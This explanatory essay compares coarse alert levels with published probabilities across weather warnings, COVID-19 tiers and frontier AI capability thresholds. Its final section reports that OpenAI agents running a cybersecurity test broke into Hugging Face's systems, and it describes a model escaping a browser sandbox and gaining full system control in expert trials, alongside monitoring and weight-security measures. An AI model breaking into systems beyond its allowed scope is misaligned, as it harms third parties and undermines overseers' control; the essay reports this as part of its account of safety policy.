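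Liefgreen and colleagues point out that exaggerating the likelihood can be reasonable when the probability is uncertain and a missed disaster would be much worse than a false alarm. A service that has lowered its cut points for severe events, as in the river town, has already allowed for this, so its forecasters will warn too often if they also raise the likelihood. The researchers add that the expense of a red warning might instead lead forecasters to understate the likelihood.

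### Five words in the wrong order

The Storm Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, forecasts severe thunderstorms and tornadoes. Its outlook for the next three days has five levels, which from lowest to highest are marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate and high.

In *Colorful Language*, Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues asked 3,006 American adults in 2019 to put these words in order, and only 6.8% gave the official order. The most common answer, from 16.8%, was slight, marginal, moderate, enhanced, high. Random guessing would produce the official order 0.8% of the time, so people did a little better than chance. The survey probably overstates the confusion, because participants did not see the words on a map, where colours surround the area of greatest risk, and because people who skipped the question left the words in a random order.

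In 2014 the Center divided the broad "slight" level because emergency managers wanted finer distinctions within it. They did not want "moderate" or "high" to change, because their plans used those levels as triggers. The Center named the upper part of the old level "enhanced slight" and then shortened it to "enhanced". Without the word "slight", the name sounds worse than "moderate", even though it is the lower level.

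Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues tested other labels on 3,000 adults in 2020 (*Exploring the Differences in SPC Convective Outlook Interpretation*). Each person saw one tornado forecast for a Saturday evening and rated their concern from 0 to 100. The table gives the median ratings for the three middle levels.

| Label | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word (slight, enhanced, moderate) | 50 | over 60 | 50 |
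| Number ("Level 2 of 5" and so on) | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Percentage (5%, 15%, 30%) | 20 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Word and level number | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| Word and percentage | 20 | 50 | 45 |

People rated the levels in the right order when numbers replaced the words, but when the numbers appeared beside the words, they still worried more about "enhanced" than about "moderate", the higher level.

Percentages also made people much less concerned than level numbers did. It is hard to say which reaction is better. The percentages give the chance of a tornado within 25 miles, so the chance of one hitting a particular house is far smaller. But the Storm Prediction Center's *SPC Convective Outlooks* notes that even in the most tornado-prone parts of the country, the normal daily chance peaks at just over 2%. So a 5% forecast is at least double the usual risk almost everywhere, which few people would guess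 from the number alone.

*The National Weather Service Storm Prediction Center's Convective Outlook*, a review for the Center by Krocak, Ernst and colleagues (2021), reports that emergency managers generally take protective action once their area reaches the "enhanced" level. Since March 2026 the outlook has taken account of how intense any storms are likely to be, and "enhanced" can now mean either a 60% chance of mostly weaker tornadoes or a 5% chance of tornadoes in its second-highest intensity group. The National Weather Service (2026) made the change so that forecasters could convey unlikely but violent threats.

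An emergency manager can tell the two situations apart because the Center publishes the probabilities and intensity groups beside the level. In *Service Change Notice 26-11*, Bunting (2026) also announced data files with continuous probabilities, which software could use to trigger a different response at, say, 12%. A plan whose only instruction is "open the operations centre at enhanced" uses none of this information.

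### Percentages in place of warnings

In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues tested whether numbers improve decisions by having 489 students play a game with 40 simulated storms, each with seven forecast updates. Players lost between 303 and 447 points for going to a shelter, depending on how long they had waited, and 1,500 if a tornado caught them outside the shelter. Players with more points left at the end earned more money.

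Some players saw the usual American alerts, with a tornado "watch" when the chance was between 13% and 24% and a "warning" from 25%. Others saw a colour, a range such as "13%–24%", a colour with a range, or an exact percentage. The researchers set the cut points so that players could make the best choice every time by ignoring the storm below 13%, waiting during a watch and sheltering during a warning.

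The players with watches and warnings made the worst decisions, although under the cost-loss model coarsening should do no harm when the cut points suit the user this well. Exact percentages reduced the expected loss from poor choices by 38%, and ranges reduced it by 22%. Players who saw only watches and warnings sheltered from 37% of the storms, compared with 26% for those who saw percentages, and many of the extra trips wasted points.

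The most useful result for a warning service is that players did about as well with ranges as with exact percentages, with no statistically clear difference. A range is a level with its cut points shown, so most of the benefit seems to come from telling people what a level means, which a service can do without changing its levels.

Colours made players' estimates less accurate when the true chance was between 25% and 40%. Players who saw only an orange bar overestimated the chance by an average of 42 points out of 100. The average error was 34 points with a range beside the colour and 25 with the range alone. Players also thought the colours showed how strong the tornado would be, although they had been told that every storm was equally severe. Gulacsik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 58% of people put the colours of the old American terrorism scale in the wrong order.

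Sheltering less often was the right choice under the rules of the game, but real tornadoes kill people. If players had lost 4,500 points for being caught, sheltering would have been worthwhile at chances as low as 7% to 10%, and the cautious players would have looked wiser. People who see the percentage can, at least in principle, adjust for such stakes themselves.

The players were 18 to 24 years old, and most lived in Washington State, where tornadoes are rare. Other experiments suggest that people with little education benefit from percentages as much as graduates do. The larger doubt is whether any format matters much in a real storm. One study of the 2008–10 tornado seasons found that people under a warning were no more likely to take shelter than others in the same county. In another study, which Taylor and colleagues describe, a risk grid improved people's understanding and trust but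 not their decisions about costly protection.

### False alarms and trust

Giving a percentage changes what people count as a mistake. If a service warns of frost and none comes, the warning looks wrong, but a forecast of a 30% chance of frost does not.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, gave people a task in which they decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast of the lowest temperature and advice from a decision aid. Adding a probability preserved trust better than reducing false alarms did. The evidence from the tornado game was weaker. Trust averaged 50 out of 100 with percentages and 43 with colours, but trust with percentages was not clearly higher than with watches and warnings.

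When people lose trust in warnings, more of them may die. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared casualties in places and periods with different shares of false alarms. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. The comparison was observational, so areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as having storms that are harder to forecast. A service can't solve the problem just by issuing fewer warnings, because false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size. The lives saved by fewer false alarms would be offset by lives lost to later or missing warnings.

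### Numbers for national security officials

President Kennedy's advisers had a numerical estimate of the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success, but they gave him a verbal description instead. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, used survey experiments with national security professionals to test how numerical probabilities affect decisions. Professionals who received them were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, although many in the field fear that precise figures make decision-makers overconfident.

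The opposite happened when the professionals had to produce the estimates themselves. Stating their judgement as a number made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. An emergency committee whose members write down probabilities before voting would therefore need some training and a record of how their past estimates turned out.

These choices were hypothetical, and the comparison was with vague wording rather than a defined scale of levels. The respondents answered as individuals, while real decisions about war or evacuation involve meetings, written plans and lawyers. Hardly anyone has tested whether an institution acts differently when a number accompanies the level.

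### When a number beside the level helps

A numerical risk estimate is most useful to people who would act at a different threshold from the official one, such as the owner of a riverside campsite. It is less useful to a school that closes only on official orders.

The label beside the percentage should be neutral, such as "Level 3 of 5", because a percentage does not correct a misleading word. The percentage should also come with a place, a period and a comparison. "A 5% chance of a tornado within 25 miles today, at least twice the normal risk" would be harder to dismiss than "5%".

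Adding likelihood information to red wind warnings, the top level, did not change how people responded, so a service would do better to use the space for instructions. At the middle levels, where people disagree most about what the label means, even a rough probability range should help. Some services, such as England's heat-health alerts, combine so many considerations that forecasters may have no single probability to publish. They could still check how often serious harm followed past alerts of each colour and print that frequency beside the colour.

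## What a coarse scale gives in return

A service that publishes only levels discards information, and its cut points encourage gaming and delay. But levels can also help different organisations act together, hold officials to a decision they made in calmer times, and hide detail that the estimate doesn't support. People may also be right to believe a coarse statement where they would distrust an exact one.

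### Starting together

Suppose a flood evacuation needs buses and shelters, and different organisations run them. If the forecaster publishes only a probability, the bus company might start at 30% and the shelter manager at 50%. When the estimate falls between the two, buses take people to shelters that haven't opened. If estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this happens a fifth of the time. If 30% and 50% are the organisations' cost-loss ratios, agreeing to start together at 40% costs each of them only 0.005 of the loss at stake, by the same calculation as for the farmer.

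The benefit comes from agreeing on a cut point, which the two organisations could do while still reading the exact forecast. Levels make agreement easier when there are many organisations, because each can write one plan for orange without negotiating with all the others. The forecaster can still publish the 66% alongside the level.

Coordination breaks down when one level means different things in different places. England introduced its COVID-19 tiers partly to end a patchwork of local restrictions, according to the House of Commons report *Coronavirus*. From October 2020, tier 1 limited gatherings to six people and closed pubs and restaurants at 10 pm. Tier 2 also banned indoor gatherings, and tier 3 banned household mixing and closed hospitality venues.

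Even so, rules sometimes differed within a tier. *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Laydon, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) reports that 30 of the 310 local authorities studied had extra measures at tier 1 that belonged to tier 2 elsewhere, and that six closed gyms at tier 3 while the rest did not. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that complex regulations, local restrictions and differences between the four nations made it hard for people to know which rules applied to them.

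### A rule written beforehand

A written cut point can help officials raise the alert level when they are reluctant to, because they only have to debate whether the risk estimate has passed it.

England's tiers had no published cut point. According to the House of Commons report, it was never fully clear what would move an area into or out of a tier. The head of the Joint Biosecurity Centre, which supplied the analysis, said that it looked at case rates, test positivity by age group and hospital admissions. Ministers then tried to agree each area's restrictions with local leaders. In October, Greater Manchester's mayor, Andy Burnham, and the government disagreed for ten days before the government imposed restrictions anyway. Infections that double every two weeks grow by about 64% in that time. A published cut point would have removed only part of the disagreement, because the two sides also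 disputed which measures were appropriate.

Austin, Texas, settled both questions in advance. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes how a task force of scientists, hospitals and officials built the city's system in spring 2020. They began with two aims that nearly everyone accepted: to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed and to keep restrictions short.

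The researchers turned these aims into an optimisation problem. They simulated the epidemic under four increasingly strict stages (blue, yellow, orange and red) and searched for the triggers that minimised the expected burden of restrictions while leaving at least a 95% chance that intensive care would have enough beds. A day in each stage counted as ten times as burdensome as a day in the stage below, so avoiding one red day was worth up to ten orange days.

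The triggers were seven-day averages of new COVID-19 hospital admissions above 10 a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. Case counts would have risen and fallen with the amount of testing, and death counts would have come weeks too late. The same triggers applied as admissions fell, but each stage had to last at least two weeks.

Yang and colleagues compared these triggers with four alternatives in 300 simulated epidemics, starting in October 2020 and lasting about a year.

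| Policy | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, optimised for intensive care | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, optimised for intensive care | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, optimised for all hospital beds | 0 | 20% |
| Four stages, France's triggers | 39 | 38% |
| Four stages, Harvard's triggers | 42 | 0% |

The two-stage policy had only yellow and red, and it needed 51 more days in red. This is weaker evidence for intermediate alert levels than it seems, because the policy dropped the orange restrictions along with the orange label. The city needed measures between mild restrictions and a lockdown, but it could have imposed them under any label.

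Having enough levels helps little if the cut points are in the wrong place. The other policies had the same four stages and measures as the first, and differed only in their indicators and triggers. France's triggers, based on the share of intensive-care beds in use, were met so late that the policy gave worse protection and a longer lockdown.

Austin soon had to revise its written rule. In October 2020, the city's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 patients from 331 beds to 200. Under the original triggers, the simulated epidemics had typically peaked at 255 patients. Yang and colleagues recalculated and advised lower triggers for orange and red. City leaders accepted the new triggers but did not announce them until admissions began to rise, because they feared undermining public trust. Austin moved to red on 23 December, and the number of intensive-care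 patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. The city stayed in red for 48 days.

A commitment is weak if officials can change it privately, but keeping this one unchanged would probably have filled the wards. Under a better arrangement, officials would specify in advance who may move a trigger and on what evidence, and would publish each change with its reason. They would also be more suspicious of loosening a rule than of tightening it.

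By March 2021, the county that includes Austin had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole. That winter, the Austin area also spent fewer days under certain state-ordered restrictions than any other area in the state. These comparisons don't adjust for differences in age, wealth and much else, so they are weak evidence that Austin's alert system saved lives.

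A threshold can also encourage preparation before anyone reaches it, and Anthropic reports that its capability thresholds spurred work on safeguards.

### When the estimate is poor

An agency that puts a risk at 37% when it can't tell 20% from 60% seems to know more than it does. Publishing "yellow" instead avoids this, but it doesn't improve the estimate. If yellow covers 10% to 40%, it excludes values between 40% and 60% that the agency considers quite possible. Publishing the range "20% to 60%" would show what the agency knows more accurately than either the number or the colour.

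Coarsening helps when the estimates are too extreme. For example, rounding slightly improved the median score of ordinary forecasters' most confident predictions. A simple rule can also work despite some errors in the model behind it. An earlier two-stage version of Austin's system, described in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, was fairly robust to uncertainty about future transmission, but not to weaker protection of the people most at risk than its triggers assumed.

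Levels based on imperfect data can still carry useful information. The *WHO Global Situational Alert System* assigned countries COVID-19 alert levels that had a rank correlation of 0.52 with hospitalisations per head (1 would be a perfect match). In most cases the alert came before the peak, though Luxembourg joined the watchlist when its hospital numbers had nearly peaked. The correlation doesn't show whether publishing levels worked better than publishing the underlying scores would have.

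### Why a range can be more believable than a number

Coordination, commitment and caution about poor estimates are all compatible with publishing the number beside the level. But an argument from game theory implies that in some circumstances nobody could believe the number. It comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which studies a well-informed sender and a receiver who has to act on the sender's report.

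Suppose a health agency knows how severe an outbreak is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. It reports the severity to a city council, which can't check the report. The council chooses the strength of its response on the same scale and wants it to equal the severity. The agency wants the response to be 0.05 higher, perhaps because it doesn't pay for the restrictions. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one it wanted.

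The council can't rely on exact reports. At a severity of 0.50 the agency wants a response of 0.55, so if the council believes the reports, the agency will report 0.55. A council that expects this will subtract 0.05, which gives the agency a reason to add 0.10, and so on.

Ranges can stop this escalation because the agency can exaggerate only by jumping to the next range, which may bring a much stronger response than it wants.

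When the council hears a range, its best response is the midpoint, the average severity within that range. The agency will report honestly only if, at each cut point, it is indifferent between the ranges on either side. The response it wants there, which is the cut point plus 0.05, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has width v and the upper one width w, the midpoints are v/2 below the cut point and w/2 above it. The halfway position is (w − v)/4 above the cut point, so

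(w − v)/4 = 0.05, and w = v + 0.2

Each range has to be 0.2 wider than the one below. Three ranges with widths v, v + 0.2 and v + 0.4 must add up to 1, which makes the lowest 0.133 wide and puts the cut points at 0.133 and 0.467. Four ranges would take up at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, more than the whole scale, so three is the maximum.

| Report | Severity | Council's response |
|---|---|---|
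| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

At a severity of 0.40, for example, the agency wants a response of 0.45. If it truthfully reports "middle", the response is 0.300, which is 0.15 too weak. Reporting "high" would produce a response of 0.733, which is 0.283 too strong, so the agency reports "middle".

The ranges get wider towards the top of the scale because the agency is tempted only to exaggerate. If the scale had three equal ranges, the first two responses would be 0.167 and 0.500. At a severity of 0.30, in the lowest range, the agency would want a response of 0.35, which is closer to 0.500 than to 0.167, so it would report "middle". Widening the higher of two neighbouring ranges moves its midpoint further away, so the agency no longer gains by exaggerating. An alert scheme whose designers chose equal bands because they look tidy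 lacks this protection, and threshold gaming can start this way.

How many levels the agency can sustain depends on how far its aims are from the council's. The table lists the maximum for several sizes of this gap, along with the council's average squared error when the agency uses that many levels.

| Extra response the sender wants | Most levels | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |
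| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 |

Crawford and Sobel show under more general conditions that reports can be more informative when the two sides' aims are closer. They also show that, before the sender learns the facts, both sides prefer the finest set of levels that gives the sender no incentive to misreport. Both would do better still if honesty were guaranteed. In the example, the agency's loss would be a constant 0.05², or 0.0025, with exact and truthful reports, compared with an average of 0.0184 with three levels.

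Goel and Thakor, in *Information reliability and welfare*, use similar reasoning to explain why credit rating agencies sort borrowers into a few categories. The agencies want to please the firms they rate as well as inform investors, but they don't want to inflate a rating too far. With coarse categories, any inflation has to be large, which discourages it. Competition between agencies can make the ratings coarser still.

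The argument fails if the receiver can check the report. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's setting with one in which senders may withhold evidence but cannot lie. Hospital admissions are close to the second setting, and Austin lost nothing by putting them on a public dashboard. A weather service that forecasts daily also builds a record that anyone can test for calibration. Secret intelligence and warnings of very rare events are harder to check, so the argument is stronger there.

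*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that a receiver with some imperfect information of their own can get less informative ranges from the sender than a receiver with none.

### Grades that more people accept

Some assessors need the cooperation of those they grade. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, show that coarse grades can then inform the public better than finer ones, because more subjects agree to take part.

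In the basic example, product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each firm knows the quality of its own product. Applying for a grade costs a firm, say, 0.4 on the same scale. The firm's gain equals the quality the public then believes its product has. The public assumes that an ungraded product has the average quality of all ungraded products.

Under exact grading, a firm with a product of quality 0.7 would get 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 by applying and 0.4 by staying out, so it doesn't apply. Only firms with products of quality 0.8 or better apply, and the public learns nothing about the other 80% of products.

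With a single pass mark at 0.5, the public values every passing product at 0.75 and every other product at 0.25. Passing is now worth 0.5 more than staying out, which covers the cost, so every firm above the mark applies. An "honours" scheme, which gives an ordinary pass to products scoring from 0.4 to 0.8 and publishes exact scores above that, does better still.

| Scheme, with an application cost of 0.4 | Share of products graded | Public's average squared error |
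|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 20% | 0.0427 |
| Pass or fail | 50% | 0.0208 |
| Honours | 60% | 0.0107 |

Exact scores beat pass-fail when applying costs less than about 0.31, because enough firms take part anyway. But Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that whenever applying costs anything, some pass-fail or honours scheme does better than purely exact grading. More elaborate schemes can help when the public already expects different quality from different firms.

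The argument does not apply when grading is compulsory or needs nobody's permission, as with hurricanes. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels from rich countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory ones gave fine or exact grades. In the US, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use.

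### England's tiers and the measures inside them

The COVID-19 pandemic produced plenty of evidence about restrictions, but much less about the value of sorting them into levels. Two studies estimated how much the measures in England's tiers reduced the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Davies, Barnard and colleagues (2021), in *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*, inferred the effect from phone location data and surveys of social contacts. Laydon and colleagues compared changes in transmission across local authorities.

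| Measures | Davies and colleagues | Laydon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | not estimated | no effect beyond the existing trend |
| Tier 2 | 2% | 6% |
| Tier 3 | 10% | 23% |
| November lockdown, schools open | 22% | not estimated |

The reproduction number averaged 1.3 the day before the tiers began, and it had to fall by 23% to reach 1, below which infections shrink. Tier 2 was too weak on either estimate, and tier 3 was just about enough on the more favourable one. Laydon and colleagues estimate that 93% of local authorities would have had shrinking epidemics by the November lockdown if all had been in tier 3, compared with the 29% that did.

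Areas also moved to a higher tier too late, which was a fault in the cut points, separate from the weakness of the measures. The epidemiologist John Edmunds warned that if tier 3 only held the reproduction number at about 1, each area would stay at the high level of infection it had reached on entering. An area that entered at 1,000 infections a week would stay near 1,000, though the same measures could have held it near 100 if they had started at that level. Angela McLean, another government adviser, said afterwards that areas should have moved up while infections were growing but still low.

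Weak measures still had some value. Davies and colleagues projected 58,500 deaths between October and March without tiers or a lockdown, 48,600 with tiers alone, and 36,800 with tiers and a four-week lockdown. The government brought tiers back in December. *Impact of tiered restrictions in December 2020 on COVID-19 hospitalisations in England* (Zhang, Hungerford and colleagues, 2025) compared tier 3 neighbourhoods with a weighted mix of tier 2 neighbourhoods, matched on their characteristics and earlier hospital admissions. Tier 3 neighbourhoods had 17% fewer admissions, a reduction of about 8,200.

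All of these figures reflect restrictions such as closing pubs and keeping households apart, and none isolates the effect of having tiers. Laydon and colleagues assigned tiers retrospectively from 1 July, according to the measures in force, so about 15 of their 18 weeks of data come from before the system existed. They acknowledge that announcing a tier might have an effect of its own. To measure it, researchers would need to compare places under the same restrictions, some with a tier label and some without. The heat-alert studies leave a similar question open.

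The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in a statement on its *Module 2 Report*, judged the English tiers unlikely to have been effective. But the Inquiry also found that Scotland's quick, stringent local measures that autumn slowed the growth in cases and avoided a nationwide lockdown. Restrictions that vary by area can evidently work if they are strong and start early.

### How many levels to have

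For coordination and commitment, a scheme needs one level for each substantively different plan. Austin had four packages of measures, so it could use four stages. Some of WHO's 2009 pandemic phases had no response of their own, so they gave officials more boundaries to argue over.

The quality of the estimate limits how many levels are useful. If the standard error is 10 percentage points and the true risk is in the middle of a level 20 points wide, the estimate has a 68% chance of falling in the right level. Widening the level to 40 points raises that chance to 95%, but leaves room for only two or three levels. The limit may be lower still if the sender has a reason to exaggerate and nobody can check. If assessment is voluntary and costly, a single pass mark may be enough, perhaps with exact scores for the best.

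A designer could therefore start with one level for each response plan that actually exists, then merge any levels that the estimates are too imprecise to separate. The service should publish the estimate or its range beside the level, unless it has a specific reason to think exact figures would be dishonest or would drive away the people it needs to assess. Few weather or health services have such a reason.

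## How AI capability levels are defined and assigned

A weather service can publish a 66% chance of rain beside its orange warning, but an AI developer that assigns a capability level usually has no single number to publish. Its estimate consists of test scores, the results of expert trials, and people's judgement about how much a model would help someone cause severe harm.

### From test scores to a level

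OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company turns this evidence into a level. OpenAI first runs automated tests. Those for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score, called an "indicative threshold", that suggests the model may have reached a level.

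If the scores are inconclusive, OpenAI can ask experts to try to misuse the model, bring in outside testers, or commission a *wet-lab study*, which tests the model's usefulness in real laboratory work. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Its decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the indicative threshold is not decisive. The group then recommends safeguards, which the company's top leadership can accept or reject.

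Assessors need this judgement because no test directly measures what the threshold describes. Suppose a model answers questions about growing a virus better than most experts. To conclude that it could help a novice make a weapon, assessors must also believe that the questions cover the hardest parts of the work, that a novice could follow the answers in a laboratory, and that a search engine would not have helped as much. If these assumptions are independent, an assessor who thinks each is 90% likely will put the conclusion at 73%, while one who thinks each is 70% likely will put it at 34%. The two might well choose different levels even though they agree about the model's score.

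### Three schemes in late 2026

The table paraphrases one weapons threshold each from OpenAI's policy, the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

| Developer | The model can… | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | not specified |
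| OpenAI (High) | give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | a world without generative AI |

A model could reach one of these three thresholds without reaching another, even though their wording is similar. Anthropic and OpenAI define theirs by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by expected harm, so its assessors also need some idea of how many people would try to build a weapon and how often they would succeed. None of the three companies puts a number on words like "significantly" or "severe" in the threshold itself.

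Of Anthropic's numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), ASL-2 was the baseline set of safeguards and ASL-3 protects against sophisticated attackers other than governments. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Since February 2026 the policy has listed thresholds without tying them to numbered levels. The July version has four:

- helping people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds
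- replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds
- having enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating, or dramatically speeding up, research in important fields such as AI itself

Anthropic thinks any developer whose model reaches one of these capability thresholds should make a strong argument that the danger is under control, but it does not promise to meet that standard in every case if other developers do not. It now uses the ASL labels only to name the safeguards on existing models. Anthropic found that listing exact controls for future models was too rigid, and it had noted in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

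OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical ones need them during development too. These triggers leave much to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the policy, also calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance is enough.

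Google DeepMind has critical capability levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. For each critical level it sets an alert threshold, which gives early warning that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off the alert but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but objects that the scheme still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

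Other developers have made similar choices. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company policies, most of which set thresholds by describing dangerous abilities.

A threshold defined with numbers still takes judgment to apply. Anthropic's research threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. To apply the second test, assessors must estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if AI tools were all that kept progress from slowing. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

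OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement also has a speed test, but it requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A tripling of the pace of AI progress would probably meet Anthropic's speed test but not OpenAI's.

### Claude Opus 4 and the zone of ambiguity

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Opus 4 was the first model it had released with ASL-3 safeguards.

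The relevant threshold was an earlier version of the one in the table, and also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but expected later models to come closer to the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing the safeguards in advance.

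When it announced the change, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons, and offered rewards to people who found ways around them. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's secure systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy files as large as the weights. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

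Further tests did not settle the question. In its account of the scheme's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high either, because a test that a model passes easily gives only a lower limit on the model's ability.

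Anthropic also supported an extensive wet-lab trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Even a clear result would have been about an older model, and the company would still have had to extrapolate from it to the new one.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it says its uncertainty made its case to them weak. A level assigned as a precaution can justify a company's decision to protect its own model, but it gives a sceptical government little evidence that the danger has arrived.

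### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's first Critical designation, in 2026, took much less time. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the company's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The rating for the next model, Astra, went from possible Critical to confirmed Critical in 25 days.

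| Date in 2026 | Conclusion | Evidence | Main actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Sol is High, not Critical | found flaws and parts of attacks, but could not complete attacks on well-protected targets alone | released Sol with stronger safeguards |
| 7 August | Astra may be Critical | preliminary tests and expert assessments | paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules; monitored all its use of tools |
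| 1 September | Astra is Critical | complete attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system | announced delays to parts of its development and release, and limits on access |
| 3 September | safeguards are sufficient | tests of refusals, monitoring and behaviour | released Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted |

OpenAI announced the August finding the day after reaching it, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The post gave no scores and said only that performance was too strong for OpenAI to rule out Critical.

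OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave much more specific evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and found and used two zero-days while taking it. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a browser's protective barrier to run commands on the computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the system.

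These results leave little doubt that Astra was more capable than Sol. But OpenAI also said that Astra could exploit unknown flaws across "many" well-protected systems, and the expert trials in its post involved only one browser and one operating system. Extending the finding from those two to "many" requires either judgement or evidence that is not in the post. Astra could also have reached Critical by carrying out new kinds of attack on any number of well-protected targets, but OpenAI does not say in the post whether it did.

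Some of the delay had a cause other than the capability level. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, beyond training and tests, specifically to the finding of 7 August. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company also encrypted saved copies of the model and required it to pass behaviour tests before staff could use it widely.

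OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. The framework did not specify any, which left OpenAI to decide on the safeguards when it already had the model.

### What "cannot rule out" means

When a developer assigns a level because it "cannot rule out" an ability, the level depends on what the developer knows as well as on what the model can do. Suppose two companies set a threshold at 100 on some scale of ability, and each must be 95% sure that a model is below it to keep the model at the lower level. If the first company's tests have a standard error of 10 points, only models that score below about 84 stay at the lower level. If the second company's tests have a standard error of 20 points, the limit falls to about 67. A model that scores 75 would stay at the lower level at the first company and move up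 at the second, only because the second company's tests are less precise.

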